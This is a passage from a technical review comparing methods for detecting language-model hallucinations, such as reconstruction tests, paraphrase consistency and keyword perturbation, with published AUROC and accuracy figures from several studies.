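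On HoVer, the comparison would probably be close because language models also score low. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to judge HoVer claims without evidence. Their accuracy was between 53% and 64%, compared with 53.5% for the hybrid. Even with the right evidence in the prompt, the language models reached only 61% to 65%, so low scores on HoVer are not specific to DiffuTruth.

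### Falsehood or unusual phrasing?

A detector can do well on FEVER without using any facts. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier to predict FEVER's three labels from the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and was only 8 points behind a leading system that used the evidence.

The main reason is that annotators, when asked to alter a true sentence, often made it false by negating it. In the development set, 90% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 96% of those of "yet to" and 97% of those of "refused to". Knowledge of the world contributed less. When Schuster and colleagues trained another classifier with ordinary word embeddings, which carry some of this knowledge, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 54.1% when they trained it with random embeddings.

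DiffuTruth's test uses only supported and refuted claims, so guessing would give 50%, and the hybrid's 66.1% can't be compared directly with the BERT classifier's 61.7%. The comparison is also unfair because the BERT classifier was trained on labelled examples of every kind. But its result suggests that a claim's wording, together with some general knowledge, could produce a score like DiffuTruth's.

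This bias could enter DiffuTruth because its diffusion model was trained only on supported claims, in which phrases such as "was incapable of being" are rare. Given "Tim Roth was incapable of being an actor", the model might produce "Tim Roth was an actor" just because its training claims are usually worded that way. The critic would label the two sentences contradictory, and this would count as a successful detection. But a true claim with the same wording would also be flagged as false.

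It's possible to work out how strong such a cue would have to be. Suppose a detector only flags certain phrases, which occur in a share f of the false claims and a share t of the true ones. Its AUROC is

0.5 + (f − t) / 2.

To match the energy's AUROC of 0.640, f would have to exceed t by 28 percentage points. A rough calculation from Schuster and colleagues' figures puts the most predictive phrases on their list in only about a tenth of the refuted claims, which would give an AUROC of about 0.55. Explicit negation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result. The rest would have to come from other habits of wording or from real knowledge in BERT, and the published results can't separate these.

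The classifier's scores fit the same suspicion. An entailment model that compares "Aristotle did not visit Athens" with "This is a true statement" may well react to the "not". Jiang and colleagues knew about FEVER's negations and limited them in HoVer: they included only some of their negated claims and made sure that 60% of these had no explicit negation word. That would take away much of what the classifier could use, and its AUROC on HoVer was close to chance. (HoVer's claims are also two to three times as long as FEVER's, which may have hurt it as well.)

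HoVer also has cues, since a BERT model trained on its labels classified 63.7% of the claims correctly without seeing any evidence. Length could be one of them, depending on which part of the collection the test claims came from, which Gautam and colleagues don't specify. In HoVer's training set, claims that draw on more articles are more often unsupported. A detector that only counted the articles behind each claim would have an AUROC of about 0.63 there, higher than any of DiffuTruth's scores on HoVer, but only 0.49 in the development set, where the labels are better balanced. Length could also explain why raw reconstruction error did better on HoVer than on FEVER, because longer claims give a diffusion model more chances to go wrong.

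Schuster and colleagues built a second test set to remove such cues. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that state a contrary fact, then paired every claim with both pieces of evidence. Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so its wording can't be used to predict the label. The accuracy of a BERT classifier that used evidence fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.3% on the new pairs. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports the same bias in classifiers that could draw on the claim's text. They were about 84% accurate on FEVER, but tended to keep the original label when the researchers swapped the evidence.

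DiffuTruth uses no evidence, so it would score exactly 0.5 on that test set by design. But some of the claims in the set would make a good test if they were judged against the real world. For example, the true claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and the false claim "Tim Roth is an American actor" differ by only one word. If the false versions in many such pairs had higher energies, the cause would have to be something the model had learned about the people.

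The results also don't test the half of the hypothesis that says false claims turn into nearby facts, because a false claim that turned into another falsehood would score just as highly. Gautam and colleagues illustrate the change with the example of Rome, but they don't count how many false claims became true when reconstructed. Reading a hundred reconstructions would have given a reasonable estimate.

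### Later work with diffusion models

No one appears to have published a replication of DiffuTruth. *Diffusion for Combating the Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a student abstract by Ahn and Kim (2026), uses diffusion differently. It averages the embeddings of several answers to one question, and a denoiser turns the average into a consensus answer. On 768 question–answer pairs, the consensus was correct 67.8% of the time, compared with 45.2% for individual answers. Ahn and Kim treat a consensus that drifts away from the facts as the sign of a hallucination, but you would need to know the facts to notice the drift. They report no AUROC for detection.

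Most later detectors that involve diffusion are designed to catch the errors of chatbots that are themselves diffusion models. *TDGNet* (2026) and *DynHD* (2026) train classifiers on what happens while such a model refines its answer. *DynHD* tracks how the model's uncertainty changes from step to step, because the pattern often differs between true and false answers. *TRE* (2026) aims to detect errors without training a classifier. These methods observe the model as it writes and don't corrupt a finished claim, so their results neither confirm nor contradict DiffuTruth.

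Two studies of larger diffusion models give more direct evidence on whether errors move towards the truth. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, real-world claims and the evidence for judging them. LLaDA gradually fills in masked tokens, so Devasier could hold a wrong verdict fixed while the model wrote the justification around it. If errors were unstable, the justification should usually have pointed back to the right verdict. It did in 44% of cases, but in the other 56% it supported the wrong verdict, mostly with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts, even though the correct evidence was in the prompt.

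Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, tested LLaDA on its own errors in 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, where every cell has exactly one right digit. When they masked a cell that the model had filled in wrongly and had it predict the cell again, the model gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 0.869. On 77 failed puzzles, they masked all the wrong cells at once, which they could do only because they had the solutions. The model then solved 6. Masking part of its earlier reasoning as well raised the number solved to 13.

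The model restored the error because the remaining text still supported it. DiffuTruth differs in that it adds noise to every word of the claim, which also weakens the surrounding text, and it tests claims about the world rather than Sudoku digits. However, the Sudoku errors resemble confident errors in that the model made them itself, whereas people wrote the claims in FEVER and HoVer. A probe on the model's activations also separated wrong cells from right ones with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the model's confidence.

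## Can the language model reconstruct a missing part of its own claim?

A chatbot can fill in a missing part of its own claim without added noise or a diffusion model. To check "The Roman Empire fell in 476", a program can remove the date, ask the chatbot when the Roman Empire fell, and compare the two dates. This basic test is black-box, meaning it needs only the chatbot's text output. A mismatch is a warning that the chatbot doesn't reproduce its claim reliably.

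### CONFACTCHECK, step by step

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, developed a version called CONFACTCHECK, which has five steps.

1. **Pick the facts.** A program splits the answer into sentences and marks the names, dates and numbers in each. These are the "key facts".
2. **Write the questions.** For each key fact, a small model trained for the task writes a question that the fact should answer.
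3. **Fill the blank.** A language model answers each question at low temperature, without seeing the original sentence.
4. **Compare.** GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the new answer matches the key fact. If it doesn't, the program flags the fact.
5. **Check the confidence.** For each fact that matched, a statistical test compares the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens with an even spread. If it can't tell them apart, the program flags the fact after all.

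A sentence's score is the share of its key facts that the program flags. The first four steps need only text, but the fifth needs token probabilities and is itself a confidence measure.

In the main example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The third win was in 2022. When the program prompts the model for each key fact, the model returns "Argentina" and the World Cup again, but changes the years to 1978, 1986 and 2022. The program flags the years, so the user can see which part of the sentence is wrong.

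A second, hypothetical example starts from the true answer that Argentina won the World Cup in 2022. To test the year, the program asks the model when Argentina won the World Cup. The model correctly answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, which doesn't match "2022", so the program flags a true fact. After the comparison, this true sentence has one flagged fact in three, the same score as the false one. The confidence check then flags "Argentina" as well, which raises the score to two in three. Gupta and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method and don't comment on the mistake.

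An entailment critic could avoid the first of these false alarms by comparing full sentences. "Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022" entails that Argentina won in 2022 but not that it won in 2006.

### How well CONFACTCHECK works

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to questions from NQ-Open, HotpotQA and WebQA, a set of simple factual questions. They also tested it on WikiBio, the GPT-3 biographies from the original SelfCheckGPT experiment. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The SelfCheckGPT results are for the version that prompts a language model to judge whether each of 20 samples supports the answer.

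| Test set | Model | Comparison only | Full CONFACTCHECK | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WebQA | Llama | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| WebQA | Qwen | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| WikiBio | Llama | – | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| WikiBio | Qwen | – | 0.85 | 0.90 |

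The full method won three times, tied once and lost four times, and both averages are 0.785. It beat the other baselines in every comparison: an older version of SelfCheckGPT, a method that rewords the question, a method that measures the spread of the model's internal embeddings, and a method that classifies single tokens.

Without the confidence check, CONFACTCHECK beat SelfCheckGPT only once in six comparisons, by 0.02, and lost by as much as 0.10. Reconstruction alone was therefore no better than agreement among samples, and the full method was competitive partly because it includes a confidence measure.

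As in the original SelfCheckGPT experiment, a large share of false answers inflates these scores. In a further test on the Phi-3 models, the smallest model answered 65% of the NQ-Open questions wrongly, and CONFACTCHECK scored 0.69, only 0.04 above guessing. The largest model answered 54% wrongly, and CONFACTCHECK scored 0.71, which is 0.17 above guessing.

Some of CONFACTCHECK's apparent mistakes are correct detections. One HotpotQA answer correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but dated its construction to 1952, decades too late. CONFACTCHECK flagged the date, but this was scored as a false alarm because the answer key covered only the name.

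CONFACTCHECK's clearest advantage is that it needs few model calls. It averaged 3.8 per NQ-Open answer, including the one to the judge, while SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples. With Llama, CONFACTCHECK took 9.5 seconds and SelfCheckGPT took 13.4. But SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54 on WebQA with either 5 or 20 samples, and with 5 it took 8.4 seconds, slightly less than CONFACTCHECK's 8.8.

When the researchers blanked out random words instead of names and dates, the scores changed only slightly, by no more than 0.02.

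### Rebuilding the question from the answer

An earlier method, *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), removes the question instead. The model first answers a new question, using a prompt that contains example questions and answers. The method then reverses the examples, so that each answer comes before its question, and adds the new answer at the end. The model must then write the question that belongs to that answer.

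Given the cast of *Inglourious Basterds*, for instance, a model should be able to work out that the question was about that film. If the cast is invented, the model will probably name another film. The program rebuilds the question five times, at gradually rising temperatures, and compares the embeddings:

score = (1/5) × Σ cosine similarity(original question, rebuilt question k).

It flags the answer if the score is below 0.91.

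In the main tests, models had to name the casts of 3,000 films and the author and year of 3,000 books. The table gives the AUROC for three ways of rebuilding the questions: with the model that wrote the answers, with GPT-3 alone, and with GPT-3 and two Llama models together.

| Answers from | Topic | Same model | GPT-3 | All three | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Films | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
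| GPT-3 | Books | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama-2 7B | Films | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2 7B | Books | 0.761 | 0.828 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2 13B | Films | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Llama-2 13B | Books | 0.771 | 0.804 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

The method performed about as well as SelfCheckGPT with the same model, and scored 0.025 to 0.056 higher with all three models. Yehuda and colleagues observed that SelfCheckGPT's samples often repeated the original mistake, but they don't give a count.

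A third test, on capital cities, was too easy to be informative. The method scored at least 0.95 on the Llama models' answers, but so did a baseline that compared the embeddings of the question and the answer without reconstructing anything.

Researchers have since used the idea for other purposes. When no answer has a clear majority among a small model's solutions to a problem, *CCQA* (2025) rebuilds the question from each solution and keeps the solution whose rebuilt question is closest to the original. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses a similar check when preparing training data.

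### Masking the relation between two things

A claim such as "Einstein received the Nobel Prize" can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Einstein, receive, Nobel Prize). *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests each part of the triple separately.

- For the subject, the model answers a question whose answer should be "Einstein".
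- For the relation, the program masks "receive" and the model predicts it several times. The score is the share of predictions that match.
- For the object, the model picks the true triple from a list in which other objects replace "Nobel Prize".

The relation is a promising part of the claim to blank out because only a limited number of relations can hold between two given things. The full method adds the three scores to a measure of agreement with ten sampled texts.

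On PHD, a set of 300 encyclopedia-style articles by ChatGPT, the full method classified 68.3% correctly, compared with 62.7% for semantic entropy. Removing the question about the subject lowered the full method's F1 from 55.4 to 36.4, a larger drop than removing relation masking, which lowered it to 52.1.

On WikiBio, the full method judged about 83.2% of the passages correctly and semantic entropy about 52.5%. But only 12 of the 238 passages were free of errors, so flagging every passage would have been right 95% of the time, more often than either method. On a more balanced subset of 60 passages, the full method got only one more passage right than a version of SelfCheckGPT.

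Splitting a sentence into triples can also hide an error. "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity" gives two true triples, one about the prize and one about the theory. The sentence is false because Einstein won for other work, but a model could still restore both triples perfectly. Fang and colleagues address this by linking the triples in a network, so that the comparison with sampled texts takes account of neighbouring facts.

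### Testing the question before there is an answer

*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) describes SELF-FAMILIARITY, a method that runs before the model answers a question. A program picks out the unusual concepts in the question and has the model explain each one in a short paragraph. It then masks the concept's name in the explanation and asks the model what the explanation is about. Each concept's score is the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer containing the original name. If the weighted average of the scores is too low, the model doesn't answer the question.

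Vicuna-13B, for example, gave a fluent but false account of Beyfortus, then a newly approved drug. When the name was missing from this account, the model had great difficulty recovering it, because it had never learned to connect the name with what the account said.

Luo and colleagues tested four models on 515 questions about 180 concepts. SELF-FAMILIARITY's AUROC was between 0.918 and 0.927. The best of seven other methods, mostly based on probabilities or repeated samples, scored 0.872 on Vicuna and 0.70 to 0.74 on the other three models. Asking the model whether it recognised the concept worked about as well as guessing on two models.

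These figures measure the detection of unfamiliar concepts, not of false answers. A question counted as risky if the model was unfamiliar with its concept, whether or not the answer was wrong. But a model that is entirely familiar with hydrochloric acid can still name the wrong gas. Of the 180 concepts, 74 were invented.

Anyone with access to a model's activations may also have a more direct method. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that activations separate invented names from real ones, and that a single component separates obscure real names from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

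### When a blank has several right answers

The problem with Argentina's three World Cups can arise whenever a question has several correct answers. Bouchard and colleagues discuss the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The obvious question is what her profession was, but she is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. If the model names one of the five at random, it reproduces the true claim only a fifth of the time.

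A detector that caught every false claim could still perform poorly if it also flagged many true ones. With one reconstruction per claim, it would flag 100% of the false claims and 80% of the true ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.6.

Rebuilding the question has the same weakness. Agatha Christie published several books in 1934, so "Agatha Christie, 1934" is the right answer to a question about any of them. This may partly explain why InterrogateLLM did worse on books than on films.

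A more specific question can rule out alternative answers. Fang and colleagues require the answer to fit other facts about the subject, which they choose because sampled texts support them. Bouchard and colleagues suggest testing the whole sentence, since "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. Another option is to discard blanks that have more than one possible answer. *ReverseMath* (2026), which creates mathematics problems by masking a number, uses a language model to reject such problems.

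### Clues in the remaining text

A question can also be too specific. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" keeps the model from answering with another profession, but it contains the answer, so a model can say yes without any information about her. *ReverseMath* also rejects problems that contain their own answer, and SELF-FAMILIARITY masks the concept's name so that the model can't copy it.

Masking the name doesn't remove every clue. Yehuda and colleagues found that if a model adds one wrong actor to an otherwise correct cast, the rest of the cast is enough to identify the film. The rebuilt question then matches the original, so the test misses the error. Diffusion reconstruction has a similar problem when the noise leaves enough of a claim for the model to restore it.

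Adding detail to the question rules out other right answers, but it can also lead the model back to the false one.

### When the model restores its own mistake

If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will supply "Sydney" again when a program removes the word and asks for the capital. Reconstructing the question from the answer is no better, and could miss the error even with a model that has learned that the capital is Canberra. If that model had to guess which country someone was asked about when they answered "Sydney" to a question about its capital, it would still output "Australia". Yehuda and colleagues call such cases "hallucinating back and forth".

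*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) describes an early version of the test. It could not identify errors caused by outdated training data, because the model used the same old information to produce both the claim and the reconstruction.

The test is more likely to catch an error that depends on the surrounding text. For the hydrochloric acid answer, CONFACTCHECK would probably ask which gas the acid gives off, without mentioning the schoolchild. The model might then answer "hydrogen chloride", as it did when the researchers removed the mention of the schoolchild themselves.

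*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives an example from a longer text. Llama-3.3-70B wrote a biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, that described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards to fit that profession. Three of five sampled biographies supported the false profession. But when the researchers asked for his profession separately, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. Neither answer is quite right, but the disagreement reveals the error.

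The same test worked less well on one of the invented awards. The model named other architecture awards and then judged that they hardly contradicted the biography.

### The same model or a different one?

When Gupta and colleagues had Llama and Qwen fill in blanks in each other's answers instead of their own, the scores barely changed. On Llama's answers, Qwen scored 0.71 on NQ-Open and 0.63 on WebQA, compared with Llama's 0.73 and 0.66. On Qwen's answers, Llama scored 0.81 and 0.70, compared with Qwen's 0.80 and 0.71. This is surprising because models of similar size share only a small part of their errors, so a second model should often fail to restore the first one's mistake.

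A likely explanation is that the second model also has gaps in its knowledge. It catches some errors that the first model would repeat, but it also fills in some blanks incorrectly when the original claim was true.

The InterrogateLLM results suggest that how much the reconstructing model knows matters more than whether it is independent of the model that gave the answer. When GPT-3 rebuilt the questions from Llama-2 7B's answers about books, the AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.761 when the Llama model rebuilt them itself. Using the Llama model instead of GPT-3 on GPT-3's answers lowered the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.646. Combining three models helped with the Llama models' answers but added almost nothing for GPT-3's. If a much stronger model is available, it may be simpler to ask it the original question.

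### Reconstruction against confidence measures

Several of these experiments ran reconstruction and a confidence measure on the same answers. A positive difference in the table favours reconstruction.

| Source | Comparison | Metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yehuda and colleagues | Rebuilding the question with the same model, against SelfCheckGPT | AUROC | −0.02 to +0.04 |
| Yehuda and colleagues | Rebuilding it with three models, against SelfCheckGPT | AUROC | +0.03 to +0.06 |
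| Gupta and colleagues | Comparison of key facts only, against SelfCheckGPT | Precision-recall area | −0.10 to +0.02 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Full CONFACTCHECK, against SelfCheckGPT | Precision-recall area | −0.06 to +0.12 |
| Fang and colleagues | The three triple tests, against semantic entropy, on PHD | Accuracy | +5 points |
| Fan and colleagues | Agreement among samples plus separate questions, against agreement alone | AUROC | +0.01 to +0.05 |
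| Bouchard and colleagues | Separate questions, against agreement among samples | AUROC | −0.16 to −0.08 |

The last row is weaker evidence against asking separate questions than it looks, because the method there isn't quite reconstruction. Bouchard and colleagues compared the new answers with each other, not with the original claim, so a model that consistently contradicted its claim would have passed. For a long answer with about 25 claims, the method also took roughly 176 extra model runs, compared with 11 for agreement among samples. When they asked about whole sentences instead of single claims, the deficit shrank to about 0.05 or less, which fits their explanation that many single claims make bad questions.

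Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence that separate questions add information, because they kept the sampled texts and the agreement measure the same. Average AUROC over six models rose from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on other topics. For GPT-4o, the gain on biographies was smaller, from 0.732 to 0.748. The method used about 47% more tokens than a competing method based on agreement.

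All these comparisons pool high-confidence errors with low-confidence ones. In CONFACTCHECK's question-answering tests, the models wrote their answers at temperature 1, so some errors probably arose because random sampling picked a less likely answer. Asking again at low temperature would produce the model's preferred answer and expose these errors, but a confidence measure should catch many of them too. None of the experiments tested reconstruction separately on errors that the model repeats every time.

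## What does changing the question reveal?

A program can also change the question and check whether the model's answer stays the same. The simplest change is a paraphrase. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, asking again with the same wording mostly repeats the error, but a new wording may make a different answer the most probable.

In an early example, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *SPUQ*) asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is 17 years older, so the answer is yes, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%. The table shows what happened when they reworded the question.

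| Wording | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 92% |
| Begins "Is it likely that" | Yes | 83% |
| "Hit" instead of "reach" | No | 97% |
| Names Lamar first | Yes | 94% |
| Begins "Is it possible that" | No | 95% |

GPT-3 gave every answer a high probability, so the reason for doubt appears only when the rows are compared. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "no" averages about 61% over the five wordings. SPUQ's own score here is 0.50, the share of rewordings that lead to the original answer (two of four).

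*SAC3* (2023) had already compared a model's answer with its answers to reworded questions. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), its aim was to catch plausible errors that a model repeats consistently.

Across five models and four sets of questions, SPUQ cut calibration error by about half on average. But paraphrasing may not account for all of the improvement, because SPUQ can also raise the sampling temperature, which makes answers vary more regardless of the wording. When Gao and colleagues tuned the method for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, using five different small sets of questions, the best settings included a higher temperature every time. Lower calibration error also doesn't guarantee that a score ranks false answers above true ones.

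### Six wordings or six samples?

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of rewording by keeping the temperature and the number of answers fixed. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table gives the AUROC for two measures of how much the answers vary: semantic entropy and the spread of the answers' embeddings.

| Measure | Questions | Six answers to one wording | One answer to each of six wordings | Twelve answers to one wording |
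|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.756 | 0.803 | 0.801 |
| Embedding spread | TriviaQA | 0.790 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 0.602 | 0.620 | 0.611 |
| Embedding spread | Natural Questions | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.692 |

Sampling one answer to each of six wordings of a question did at least as well as sampling twelve answers to a single wording. Rewording the question and raising the temperature both improved the AUROC, but only raising the temperature made the answers less accurate.

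Rewording the question helped most with a post-trained model. With twelve answers per question, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC for Llama 2's chat version from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base version scored about 0.88 and 0.78 either way, so rewording closed about half the gap between the two versions. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that post-training creates many confident errors, although Cox and colleagues pooled all errors and didn't test the confident ones separately.

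The embedding measure also shows where the variation comes from:

total spread = average spread within each wording + spread between the wordings' averages.

On TriviaQA, with two wordings of each question and six answers to each wording, the second term made up 38% of the total for the chat version and 34% for the base version. Cox and colleagues put the figure for a model unaffected by wording at about 17%, which is above zero because six samples give only a rough average. Both versions were therefore sensitive to wording, the chat version only slightly more than the base version.

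### When rewording adds little

A later method gained much less from paraphrases. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reworded each question three times, sampled eight answers to each version and computed the semantic entropy of all the answers together. They also improved how answers are grouped by meaning, using a combination of exact matches, embeddings and an entailment critic. They tested each change separately to find which one helped. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, which the model answered here without seeing the passages.

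| Questions | Model | Semantic entropy | With rewording | With better grouping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD | Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA | Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

Rewording alone raised the score slightly on TriviaQA and lowered it on SQuAD. With better grouping, rewording added about 0.05 for Qwen but almost nothing for Llama. One possible reason is that rewording a question also changes how the model phrases its answer, which makes the critic more likely to split matching answers into different groups.

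The number of rewordings also matters. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tried 30 paraphrases of each question. Among the errors that at least one rewording corrected, the typical error was corrected by only 17% of the rewordings for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. If each rewording independently has a 17% chance of producing the right answer, three have a 43% chance of producing it at least once, and ten have an 84% chance. Detecting an error is easier than correcting it, because any change of answer is a warning, even a change to another wrong answer. That may be why SPUQ's calibration stopped improving at about five altered prompts.

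Some kinds of error usually persist when the prompt changes. Ganesh and colleagues varied the structure of the prompt around multiple-choice questions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, this changed the models' answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, it changed only about a fifth of answers for several models, although their accuracy on the two sets was similar. This may be because the models learned TruthfulQA's misconceptions in many different wordings.

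Rewording a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7B models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some wrong answers became right, but more changed the other way. A detector that flags every changed answer would also flag the answers that were originally right.

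### Confidence scores also shift

A paraphrase can change a model's confidence even when its top answer stays the same. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this using conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The method first records the probability the model gave to the right answer on questions with known answers. It then sets a threshold that 90% of those right answers pass. For a new question, it keeps every option that passes. As long as the new questions are like the old ones, about 90% of the sets should contain the right answer.

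Rewording the new questions can break that condition. For Phi-3-small on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a score adapted from SPUQ produced answer sets that contained the right answer 90.3% of the time. When the researchers reworded only the new questions, this fell to 84.5%. A confidence threshold that works for one style of question may therefore fail for another.

Averaging Qwen3-8B's raw probabilities over several wordings of a question made its set of options less stable. With a single wording, an average of 0.36 options entered or left the set when a question was reworded. With probabilities averaged over six wordings, the figure rose to 0.58. A small classifier trained on the model's activations reduced it to 0.20 without using any paraphrases. Adding paraphrases, both in training and when answering, reduced it further to 0.17, so most of the improvement came from training on labelled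 answers.

Some measures are less sensitive. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases left a calibrated measure of uncertainty largely unchanged, but changing the order of the evidence changed it more.

### The wrong musician

A paraphrase changes much of the question at once, so it doesn't show which part caused an error. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead remove one phrase at a time.

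In the paper's opening example, the model must say whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. The suggested explanation is that the record label fits both men but is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training text, and that this link outweighs the word "not".

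Tong and colleagues call an association that leads to an answer a "key". If the model knows the relevant facts, its preference depends on two ratios:

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ [π(right key) / π(wrong key)] × [P(question | right key) / P(question | wrong key)]

Here π is how common a key was in training, and the second ratio is how much better the question fits one key than the other. Suppose the key that leads to Clapton was six times as common as the key that leads to Stewart, but the question fits the Stewart key three times as well. The product is 1/6 × 3 = 1/2, so the model favours Clapton by two to one. The formula assumes that the model learns these associations in proportion to their frequency in its training text.

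An experiment with invented people supports the claim about frequency. The researchers gave three small models extra training on 50 pairs of fictional people and varied how often the text linked each person to an institution. In a later question, the institution applied equally to both people, so it should not have affected the answer. But the more unequal the links had been in training, the more the institution shifted each model towards the person it had appeared with more often.

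### Removing a phrase, then testing the rest

The detector has two stages, followed by a classifier.

1. **Find the most influential phrase.** The program divides the prompt into two-word phrases. It neutralises each in turn by replacing its embeddings with the model's average embedding, which removes the meaning but keeps the position. It then measures how far the chosen answer's lead over a rival answer falls. The lead is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token.
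2. **Delete it and repeat.** The program deletes the phrase with the largest effect, whether positive or negative, and tests the remaining phrases in the same way.
3. **Classify the pattern.** A classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong takes the results of both stages, together with some of the model's activations, and estimates whether the original answer is right.

A model may correct a wrong answer when a misleading phrase is deleted, because it has evidence for the right answer that the phrase was outweighing. Without "Warner Bros. Records", the clue about the All-Stars may lead the model to switch to Stewart. The second stage should then find that the new answer depends heavily on that clue. If the model had chosen Stewart from the start, the All-Stars clue would probably have been the most influential phrase. Deleting it would leave only a record label that fits both men,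 so the model would become unsure but have no strong reason to switch.

Two examples about scientists show the difference.

| Chosen answer | Phrase removed | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Higgs (wrong; the answer is Stephen Hawking) | "received an honorary doctorate" | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Shinya Yamanaka (right) | "and the Canada Gairdner" | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Removing the phrase about the doctorate reversed the preference and gave the right answer. Removing the phrase about the Gairdner prize left Yamanaka ahead by just 0.01. The size of the first effect would have been misleading, because it was 1.00 for the wrong answer and 1.62 for the right one. Over about 1,000 questions, neutralising a keyword had an average effect of 0.45 on wrong answers and 0.50 on right ones. A large effect shows only that the answer depends on a phrase, as a right answer should when that phrase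 identifies it.

Tong and colleagues also tested how often the model recovered from 91 errors where one keyword supported the wrong answer and another supported the right one. When they resampled at a temperature of 0.8 without changing the question, the model gave the right answer 38% of the time. This rose to 52% when they neutralised the keyword supporting the wrong answer, and fell to 15% when they neutralised the keyword supporting the right one. Neutralising an unrelated phrase instead left the rate at 38%. The misleading keywords therefore contributed to the errors, but removing them often wasn't enough. The errors were also not fully stable, since resampling alone produced the right answer more than a third of the time.

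### How well it detects errors

The main test uses ScientistQA, in which the model answers each question by choosing between two scientists. For one subset, the researchers checked separately that the model knew the relevant facts. The other tests use TriviaQA, GSM8K (arithmetic problems), and DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage). The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
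|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Best probe on activations | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| MiniCheck, chosen answer only | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.604 |
| MiniCheck, chosen answer against rival | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

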